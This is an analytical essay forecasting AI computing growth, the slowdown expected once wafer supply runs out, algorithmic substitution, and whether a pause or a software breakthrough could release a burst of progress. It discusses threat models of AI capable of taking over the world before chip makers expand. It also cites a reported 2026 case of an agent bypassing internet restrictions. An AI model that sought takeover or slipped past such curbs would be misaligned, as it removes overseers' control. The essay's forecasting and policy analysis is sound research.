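Once AI firms have taken most of the wafers they can get from other customers, the computing power available for AI will probably grow about 1.5-fold a year, instead of more than threefold. AI progress should slow later than the growth in computing power, and by less, because better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as more computing power has. The size of the slowdown depends on whether algorithms keep improving when researchers get few extra chips for their experiments. The evidence on that is poor, because the numbers of chips and researchers have grown at the same time as algorithms have improved.

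### Two forecasts of the slowdown

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov attributes most of the growth in computing power for AI training to higher spending. He compares the roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips that OpenAI was to have at its Abilene site in 2026. That is about 160 times as much computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold growth a year. The cost of the largest training system rises 2.35-fold a year, while computing power per dollar improves 1.4-fold.

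On this trend, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion was borderline plausible, but that nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops rising, only the 1.4-fold improvement remains. He describes this as 3.7 times slower, which is a ratio of logarithms:

*ln(3.55) ÷ ln(1.4) = 1.27 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 3.7*

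Any given increase in computing power takes 3.7 times as long. The doubling time is 25 months instead of six or seven, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov expected between 2022 and 2028 would take until about 2050.

Romeo Dean starts from chips. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a commenter whose figures match Dean's *Compute Forecast*, and who is presumably Dean, splits the growth of the largest training runs into three factors:

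*1.35 (performance per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (area of AI chips made) × 1.5 (one run's share of all AI chips) ≈ 3.3*

The 1.65 depends on spare capacity, and a share can't keep rising for ever. If a company with 20 per cent of the world's AI chips increased its share by half every year, it would have all of them in four years. Dean expected later growth of about 1.3-fold in area and 1.2-fold in performance, with no further rise in the share, which gives 1.56-fold a year. Against his starting rate, which he rounded to 3.4, the slowdown is:

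*ln(3.4) ÷ ln(1.56) = 1.22 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 2.8*

Dean suspected that Nesov's projected slowdown was too severe, partly because chip designers would have to accept lower profits once spending stalled. Nesov replied that removing every avoidable margin would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60 per cent, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

A different correction closed most of the gap. Nesov had assumed that the largest budgets would stop growing. He then compared the largest projects of the dot-com bubble, worth $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, with the $80 billion a year that the biggest technology companies could spend 25 years later. The comparison suggested that spending on the largest system might grow about 1.1-fold a year after a crash and recovery. Multiplying this by 1.4 gives growth in computing power of about 1.55-fold a year, almost the same as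 Dean's figure, and brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

Nesov revised his figure during the discussion, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The limits on chip making provide a partly separate check. If the supply of EUV machines lets advanced capacity grow about 20 per cent a year, and new manufacturing processes improve chips by 10 to 41 per cent a year, computing output grows 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Better chip design could add to this.

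Growth could also turn out lower. One commenter pointed out that chip designers pay for research out of sales, so if spending on chips stalls, chips may also improve more slowly. Nesov answered that advances in chip making take many years, and that the spending of the 2020s has yet to show its full effect.

Based on the figures in earlier sections, the slowdown will probably start between late 2027 and mid-2030, unless a memory shortage brings it forward. AI chips use perhaps 19 to 28 per cent of advanced wafers in 2026. If AI's wafer use keeps growing 82 per cent a year and total capacity grows 20 per cent, AI's share will reach half between late 2027 and late 2028, and 100 per cent between mid-2029 and mid-2030.

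Extra computing power may also be less useful by then. Nesov calculated that a model trained on the $140 billion system would ideally need about 1,400 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). A large unfiltered archive of the web held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers could repeat text, or train on video and AI-generated text, but he doubted that repeating the same text 14 times would work well.

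### How the AI 2027 compute forecast has fared

Dean published his forecast in April 2025. He expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. So far, growth has been faster than he predicted:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
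| Growth during 2025 | 2.1-fold | About threefold |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | About 50 million at the latest growth rate |
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue | $50 billion by the end of 2026 | Almost $70 billion in September 2026 |
| Spending on data centres in 2026 | $600 billion, for AI worldwide | $725 billion planned by four companies, for all purposes |

The chip figures come from Epoch AI's estimates of sales and its recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. The revenue figure is for OpenAI and comes from unnamed sources, according to Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The spending plans come from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

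The forecast was less accurate about where the shortage would appear. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit production, as they did in 2025. But he also thought wafers were "very unlikely" to become a bottleneck within three years, because AI chips would need no more than about 40 per cent of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 capacity by 2027. That percentage may turn out to be roughly right, but Dean was wrong to treat the two nodes as one pool, because the main AI chips were all about to move to N3. Chiam and colleagues found a shortage of N3 capacity less than a year later.

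AI firms have got more chips than Dean expected partly by using up the spare manufacturing capacity sooner, so faster growth now does not mean the slowdown will be milder.

### Can very powerful AI arrive before the factories expand?

A slowdown in computing matters less if AI systems become extremely capable before it takes hold. In a LessWrong post, AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen asked whether a leading developer could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to raise chip production more than ten times above the existing trend. They did not count switching fabs from phone chips to AI chips, because AI firms could pay for that with far less revenue than new fabs would need.

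Greenblatt and Mallen cared about the order of events because new fabs take years and need help from many outsiders. If a developer had to sell AI labour to ASML first, the world would see how powerful AI had become, and ASML and the Dutch government would gain some say over what happened next. If AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives before 2040, they put the chance that a developer could avoid selling to ASML first at about 75 per cent, and the chance that one actually would at about 60 per cent.

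A commenter thought these numbers were too high. They argued that AI had improved because hardware, algorithms and spending all grew together. Hardware production had always expanded more slowly than algorithms improved, so the historical trend already included the effect of slow fab growth. The commenter questioned why algorithms would suddenly run ahead.

A co-author, probably Greenblatt, replied that the trend did not include it. Individual AI companies had raised their hardware spending three- to fourfold a year, but the world's chip production had grown far more slowly. AI had made up the difference by taking a larger share of production, by then about 20 per cent of TSMC's volume. If the trends continued, AI would need more than 100 per cent of TSMC's volume by 2027.

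The date was too early for TSMC as a whole but close for N3 alone, where AI's share is projected to be 86 per cent in 2027. But the argument is right, and it is the strongest reason not to assume the recent trend will continue.

The commenter then pointed out a tension in this reply. It implied that AI progress would soon fall below its trend, yet its author still expected takeover-capable AI before chip makers had time to expand. The author answered that if such AI took until 2040, there would probably be a long "winter" followed by faster progress near the end. Chip makers might then have time to build ten times as many fabs, but he thought this would require AI to produce well over $1 trillion of economic value a year, and he doubted it would do so long before it could take over.

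### Will AI revenue pay for new fabs?

The trillion-dollar figure is a reasonable order of magnitude. Greenblatt and Mallen put TSMC's revenue at about $100 billion a year, so ten times as many chips at the same prices would cost about $1 trillion a year, not including the data centres to house them.

AI revenue is still well below that but growing quickly. Besides OpenAI's almost $70 billion, Anthropic had annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Together they take in about $135 billion a year, roughly a seventh of $1 trillion. If their combined revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in mid-2028. The economic value of AI could reach $1 trillion sooner, since other companies also sell AI and customers usually gain more than they pay.

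Such growth may not last. Nesov estimated that a product mildly useful to everyone earns a technology giant around $100 billion a year, and that AI companies would stop growing near that level if their systems stopped getting much better. To earn several times more, their systems would have to do much of the work that people are now paid to do, a market worth tens of trillions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic are both close enough to $100 billion that it should be clear within two years whether he was right.

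Four companies plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, more than five times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about $180 billion per company, more than twice the $80 billion that Nesov used as his benchmark. Money is therefore less of a constraint than he expected, at least for now, and counting wafers, as Dean does, is probably the better way to forecast the next few years.

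But most of this money buys chips and buildings, not fabs. TSMC's budget for 2026 is less than a tenth of what the four companies plan to spend. Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution has already cost the largest technology companies a lot of revenue. Even if AI revenue reached $1 trillion in 2028 and led TSMC to build much faster, the resulting fabs would open in 2030 or 2031, which could shorten the slowdown but would be too late to prevent it.

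### Can better algorithms replace the missing chips?

A better algorithm can train an equally capable model with less computing power. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes such improvements as a significant driver of progress, alongside the computing power used for training, which grows about fourfold a year. In the discussion under his post, Greenblatt estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of three to four each year. At the middle of that range, 3.5, algorithms have contributed about as much as Nesov's 3.55-fold growth in hardware.

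If algorithms kept improving at that rate while hardware growth fell to 1.55-fold, the two together would still advance at two-thirds of the old pace. The difficulty is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. Greenblatt guessed, partly from asking around, that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. In a standard economic formula, this gives:

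*research input = computing power^0.4 × labour^0.6*

The exponent is 0.4 because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. He also estimated that research labour had grown about 1.6-fold a year, after allowing for less experienced staff and for the difficulty of dividing research among more people. If algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of research input (both in logarithms), we can work out how far the slowdown would spread:

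| After hardware growth falls to 1.55-fold a year | Gain from algorithms per year | Combined gain per year | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve as before | 3.5-fold | 5.4-fold | 67% |
| Experiments suffer, but research labour keeps growing | 2.1-fold | 3.2-fold | 46% |
| Experiments suffer and research labour stops growing | 1.3-fold | 2.0-fold | 28% |

The middle row seems the most plausible if people still do most of the research. A company whose spending has stalled is unlikely to keep hiring at the old rate, which makes the bottom row more likely. But AI systems already do part of the research, which has the opposite effect.

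Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could accelerate its own development, compared two estimates of how fast training became more efficient in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured the computing needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson suggests Epoch's rate was faster because researchers with ever larger machines could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. If he is right, over two-fifths of the faster rate depended on hardware growth. The data come from an older kind of AI, but they fit the middle row of the table better than the top one.

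Algorithmic progress could speed up without extra chips if AI systems took over the research, because each improvement would supply more AI labour for finding the next. This loop accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort, and fades if it doubles less than once. Davidson's median estimate is 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 58 per cent chance that the number is above one. Greenblatt gave roughly even odds that software alone could produce at least five years' worth of algorithmic progress in such a burst.

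These estimates are fragile, because one debatable assumption can determine whether the loop fades or becomes explosive. Another participant reworked Greenblatt's figures and got 0.9, just too low for acceleration. Greenblatt then said that a doubling in algorithmic efficiency might be worth two doublings of AI labour, which would raise the result to 1.8.

Even without AI researchers, slower growth in computing power would take time to affect AI progress. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding computing power and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half, because they would learn to make better use of what they had. If growth in computing power slows greatly by 2029, the commenter expects AI progress to be obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032.

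### Can AI speed up chip design and chip production?

In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman pointed out that people do most of the work of improving hardware. Computer time is not the main cost when Nvidia designs chips, TSMC makes them or ASML builds lithography machines. If AI could do that work, better AI would lead to more and better chips, which would run more AI.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip designs, or helps to produce more chips. They differ mainly in how long one cycle takes. Developers can use new software once they have trained or updated a model, which takes weeks or months. A new chip design takes months to manufacture and often needs a second attempt. Producing more chips requires new fabs and machines, so one cycle takes years.

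The chip-design loop can work in existing fabs. But to make up fully for a share of wafers that has stopped rising, it would have to double performance per unit of wafer area every year, as in the earlier worked example. Energy efficiency would have to rise almost as fast, because engineers can't let chips give off much more heat per square millimetre. Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for about a 140-fold improvement in silicon, which would last about seven years at that rate. That is long enough to cover the wait for new fabs, but no AI system has yet produced gains of that size.

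The chip-production loop has far more room to grow, since the world could build many more fabs, but it depends on physical work. Opinions differ widely on how soon AI could do all of that work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra says that AI able to sustain itself without people is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Fabs could expand much faster well before then, because people could still do whatever machines could not. But AI has so far done little to shorten fab construction, so this loop is unlikely to soften a slowdown that begins before 2030.

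### How to tell which view is right

Researchers can't easily tell from past data how much AI progress depends on chips, because every input grew at once. A commenter on Greenblatt and Mallen's post wanted Epoch AI to collect figures from AI companies on their staff, the computing power they use for experiments and the improvements they find, but doubted the companies would share them. If a company moved many of its chips from research to serving customers and its algorithms kept improving at the same rate for more than two or three years, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.4 would be too high.

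The slowdown will be a better test. Suppose sales of AI computing power grow less than 1.7-fold a year from 2029. If AI systems are still improving at the old pace in 2032, after the expected lag, algorithms or AI researchers will have made up for the slower growth in computing power. If progress has fallen to about half its old pace or less, Nesov and Dean's forecasts of computing power will have been a good guide to AI capability as well.

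Some signs should appear earlier. If high revenue is going to pay for a much faster expansion, then at least two years before the extra chips appear, ASML will have to plan for well over the 110 or so EUV machines a year now expected in 2028. If dies start to gain 14 per cent in speed every few months without a new process, instead of over three years as between the H100 and the B300, AI is probably speeding up chip design.

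## Could a pause or a software breakthrough release another burst?

Either a pause or a software breakthrough could release another burst of progress. The burst after a pause would probably be smaller than critics of a pause fear, because chip makers would sell fewer chips and build fewer fabs once their biggest customers stopped training new models. A much more efficient algorithm could have a larger and quicker effect, because it would run on the millions of chips already in data centres.

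### How a pause could store up progress

The case against a pause is that chips would keep improving and data centre operators would keep buying them while governments forbade larger training runs. Capabilities would then jump when the ban ended, and safety researchers would have less time to study each new level.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman argued for an early start, though not against a ban. He wrote that slower progress later "gives us more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem". Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* objected that his plans for chip production worked against this.

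In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose applied the hardware overhang argument to a pause in AI development. She noted that most pause proposals covered only software, because so many industries use GPUs that a ban on better hardware would be much harder to pass. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years. She argued that lifting the pause all at once would cause "a rapid and fairly discontinuous increase in AI capabilities".

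A factor of 16 is only a little more than two years of recent growth, since the largest training systems have been growing 3.55-fold a year by Nesov's count. A much larger burst would require companies to keep buying chips during the pause or to return with bigger budgets.

Belrose thinks lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, because permitted training runs would still grow faster than they would have without a pause. That is true, but they need not grow faster than they do now. If the stock of AI computing power grew 1.55-fold a year, the rate Nesov and Dean expect after the slowdown, it would be nine times as large after five years. If regulators then let training runs catch up over three more years, the runs would grow by:

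*1.55 × 9^(1 ÷ 3) ≈ 3.2-fold a year*

Belrose doubts that governments would follow such a careful schedule, and she may well be right.

### How fast would progress be afterwards?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab's progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimates that this takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, the lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it pauses, and quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. After a one-year pause, the lab therefore has four times the computing power and works twice as fast as it would have at the start.

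Gan's equations also show how much depends on the supply of chips. The last column of this table replaces his growth rate with 1.55-fold a year:

| Pause before the period begins | Length of the period if computing power doubles every six months | Length if it grows 1.55-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 25 months |
| 1 year | 11 months | 21 months |
| 2 years | 7 months | 17 months |
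| 5 years | 1 month | 10 months |

At Gan's growth rate, a five-year pause ends in something close to an explosion. At the slower rate, progress after the pause is about two and a half times as fast as it would have been without one, but people still have most of a year to react.

A pause can lower the risk of catastrophe even if progress is faster afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points, from an assumed 75 per cent, because the lab spends less time at each dangerous level when it resumes. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab then holds a more dangerous system for a year. Gan assumes that the danger of each advance does not depend on its speed. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, as people who worry about an overhang believe, even an early pause could raise the risk.

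Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a more extreme case. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would hold back AI software from about 2030 while they continued to build computing power, which would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes a software-driven explosion in AI capabilities about five times faster. The explosion would therefore run 25 times faster than in 2030 if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040, when progress that would have taken a year could take a day.

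Growing 100-fold in three years requires almost fivefold growth a year, which is faster than AI computing grows now and far beyond what ASML's plans for EUV machines would allow. Plan A assumes that AI and robots will greatly speed up construction. If the stock grew 1.55-fold a year, it would grow 80-fold in ten years, and by the same rule the explosion would be about 21 times faster.

Growing stocks of chips also make an agreement harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a country six months behind a paused leader. If it secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, but if it resumes two years later, it needs less than six. In his main example, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement for only about 19 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them. He again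 assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If it grew 1.55-fold a year instead, research speed would take about five years to rise as much as it does in those 19 months.

### Why the burst might not come

Jeffrey Heninger, whose search found only one historical case, the land speed record, also gave reasons in his AI Impacts post to doubt that an AI pause would end in a burst. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that passed it still exists, and the industry that opposes it has become poorer and less influential. For example, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted all experiments that combined DNA from different sources. A conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still stricter than before 1974.

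Investors who expect a ban to last will put their money elsewhere, and students may choose other careers. The investors could return quickly, but the students will not, so a field may need years to rebuild its workforce.

Heninger's third reason for doubt is that chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve their products if AI companies stopped buying them. AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for Google's TPUs, whereas racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines.

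A reader of the AI Impacts post replied that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to rely too much on comparisons with other technologies. But the reader assumes that chips would keep improving at the same rate, which Heninger questions.

Even a company with plenty of chips might not catch up immediately. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a lab that resumes larger training runs would catch up to its old trend or only resume its old rate of improvement. Some algorithms work only at a larger scale, and researchers cannot test those while large runs are illegal. But if other research continued, they could develop many smaller improvements and apply them all at once when the ban ended.

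### Would anybody keep buying chips?

A ban on training would leave most uses of AI chips legal. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to other companies' language models and to systems that recommend posts and advertisements. If the five use half their computing power to improve their models, as Gan assumes for a typical lab, a ban would free at most about a quarter of the world's AI chips.

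But chip sales depend on how fast use grows, not on how much use there is. By the end of 2026, chip makers will have sold roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, about 30 million of them in that year. Suppose a ban then frees 12.5 million, and the other uses, which occupy 37.5 million, take over the freed chips before anybody buys new ones:

| Growth in other uses in the first year | New chips needed | Compared with sales in 2026 |
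|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6 million | 79% lower |
| 2-fold | 25 million | 17% lower |
| 2.6-fold | 48 million | 58% higher |

Other uses would have to grow 2.1-fold in a year to keep chip sales level. They might grow that fast at first. GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, so some customers who could not afford enough computing power would buy more if the price fell. Cheaper chips also let existing models run longer on each problem, which improves their answers. But much of the recent growth came from customers attracted by better models, and use seems unlikely to double every year if the models stay the same.

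The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option in which governments would require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models during a pause. This would protect the companies' income, but that income would help pay for the chips that make a later burst possible, so a pause that burdens companies less would allow a larger burst afterwards.

### What would the factories make instead?

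If AI orders fell sharply, TSMC would first offer the spare wafers to its other customers. Giving phone makers half of the N3 wafers that AI uses in 2026 would increase their supply by more than 70 per cent while phone sales are falling. They would not need nearly that many, so TSMC would have to cut prices or leave lines idle. Lower prices could lead makers of other chips to move from older nodes to N3. Fortune (2025) reported advice that the industry look for uses outside AI in case the boom ended.

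Memory makers could switch more easily. If they converted half of their HBM lines back to ordinary DRAM, its supply would rise by roughly 15 to 20 per cent, and the shortage that has made phones more expensive would soon ease. Packaging plants have hardly any customers outside AI, so many would stand idle.

If these factories still had their machines and staff, they could probably restore their output of AI chips within six months of the first new orders, since fabs make the dies about four months before a finished chip ships. Packaging plants would already have the capacity to package those dies. A pause can therefore leave an overhang of factory capacity even if nobody stockpiles chips.

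New fabs would still take years to build. Fabs already under construction when a pause began would probably open, so capacity would keep growing for the first two or three years. After that, growth would depend on orders placed during the pause. TSMC cut its investment in 2023 and 2024 while demand for AI was rising, so it would be unlikely to invest heavily during a pause with no certain end.

A short pause therefore leaves chip making almost intact, but little progress can build up in that time. Much more could build up during a long pause, but chip makers would also have more time to cut back. In the weakest case in the table above, with sales of 6 million a year, the stock would grow only 1.6-fold in five years instead of ninefold.

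After a pause, chip designs might catch up faster than the stock of chips. During the pause, phone makers would keep paying for new manufacturing processes, while AI chip designers with fewer sales might stay on old ones. AI chips, which now use nearly the newest processes, would then fall behind. If new processes improve chips by 10 to 41 per cent a year, the first designers to switch to the newest process after five years would improve their chips between 1.6-fold and 5.6-fold.

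### Limiting chips instead of training

Governments could avoid a build-up of chips by limiting chip production instead of AI software. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new computing capacity and fab construction, while developers slowly improve their software. Governments could allow more chips later if the ban proved to be a mistake, but reversing a build-up would mean destroying expensive data centres and fabs.

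The main drawback is that progress through software may be less safe. Developers with fewer chips have more reason to use smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read, rather than large models that write out their reasoning in words. Algorithms are also easier to steal than chips, so secret projects could benefit from the improvements.

A limit on chip production would not remove the chips that already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore combines limits on training with ways to locate existing chips. *The Scramble*, a list of open questions about slowing AI development, includes the question of whether companies would also have to accumulate chips more slowly.

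We cannot tell from the training pauses of 2026 whether a pause releases a burst of progress. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Other companies kept developing AI and buying chips, and chip makers had no reason to change plans they had made years earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate it grows by about 5 per cent in two weeks, so even if OpenAI caught up completely after the two-week pause, the jump would be too small for outsiders to notice.

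### How a better algorithm could multiply AI systems

A software breakthrough could release a burst even if there had been no pause. If a new algorithm lets a chip do ten times as much useful work, existing data centres can run ten times as many AI systems as soon as their owners install the software.

About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Nobody knows how many chips it would take to run an AI system that could do a skilled person's job, so assume eight, the number in a standard server:

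*before: 16 million ÷ 8 = 2 million systems*

*after a tenfold gain: 16 million ÷ 0.8 = 20 million systems*

A system that runs day and night works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so the gain would be like adding over 70 million workers. By the end of 2026, about 40 million H100-equivalents could be running, which would raise the totals to 5 million systems before the breakthrough and 50 million after it. If each system needs 80 chips instead of eight, the system and worker counts are ten times smaller, but the breakthrough still multiplies them by ten.

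At 1.55-fold a year, the stock of chips would take more than five years to grow tenfold. Algorithms normally improve much faster. If efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year, as Greenblatt estimated for training, a tenfold gain takes about 22 months. Such a gain would count as a burst only if it came within weeks or months.

There may be room for a software breakthrough that makes AI much more efficient. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* compares a modern data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much power as a large light bulb. Eight H100s draw about 5,600 watts, about 56 times as much as a person. The human example shows that intelligence can run on very little power, but it doesn't show that anyone will soon find an algorithm that does the same on silicon.

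According to the same page, using most of the world's chips for the smartest AI would not prevent a burst, because that AI might discover an algorithm that lets a thousand successors run on the same machines.

### Why a chip shortage does not rule this out

New chips are in short supply, but a better algorithm would get more out of the chips that companies already own. They have more of these because demand has been so strong.

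The need to serve existing users would slow the switch. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for about 210,000 systems in the example, or 2.1 million after the breakthrough, but it needs some of those chips to serve about a billion users. If the new algorithm also worked for those users, OpenAI could serve them with a tenth of the chips and free the rest, unless lower prices brought in many more requests. To run more systems than its own chips allow, it would have to rent chips or share its discovery. Only a few companies would have to agree, because Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

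Memory could be a tighter limit. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of HBM. Suppose each AI system needs half of that for itself. If the new algorithm cuts calculations tenfold but needs just as much memory, each server can run only two systems instead of ten. The breakthrough then doubles the number of systems but leaves most of each processor's speed unused. Systems that share one copy of a model need less memory each, but each still has to store its own work in progress.

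Networking matters less if each system fits in a single server, because copies rarely have to exchange much data. But if one system has to run across thousands of chips, the new algorithm needs large clusters with fast links, so many older or scattered chips are of little use.

The algorithm also has to suit the chips. On an H100, an algorithm that could not use the matrix units would run at only about a sixteenth of the chip's speed, which would more than cancel a tenfold gain. The stock of chips is therefore most useful for a breakthrough that resembles today's AI.
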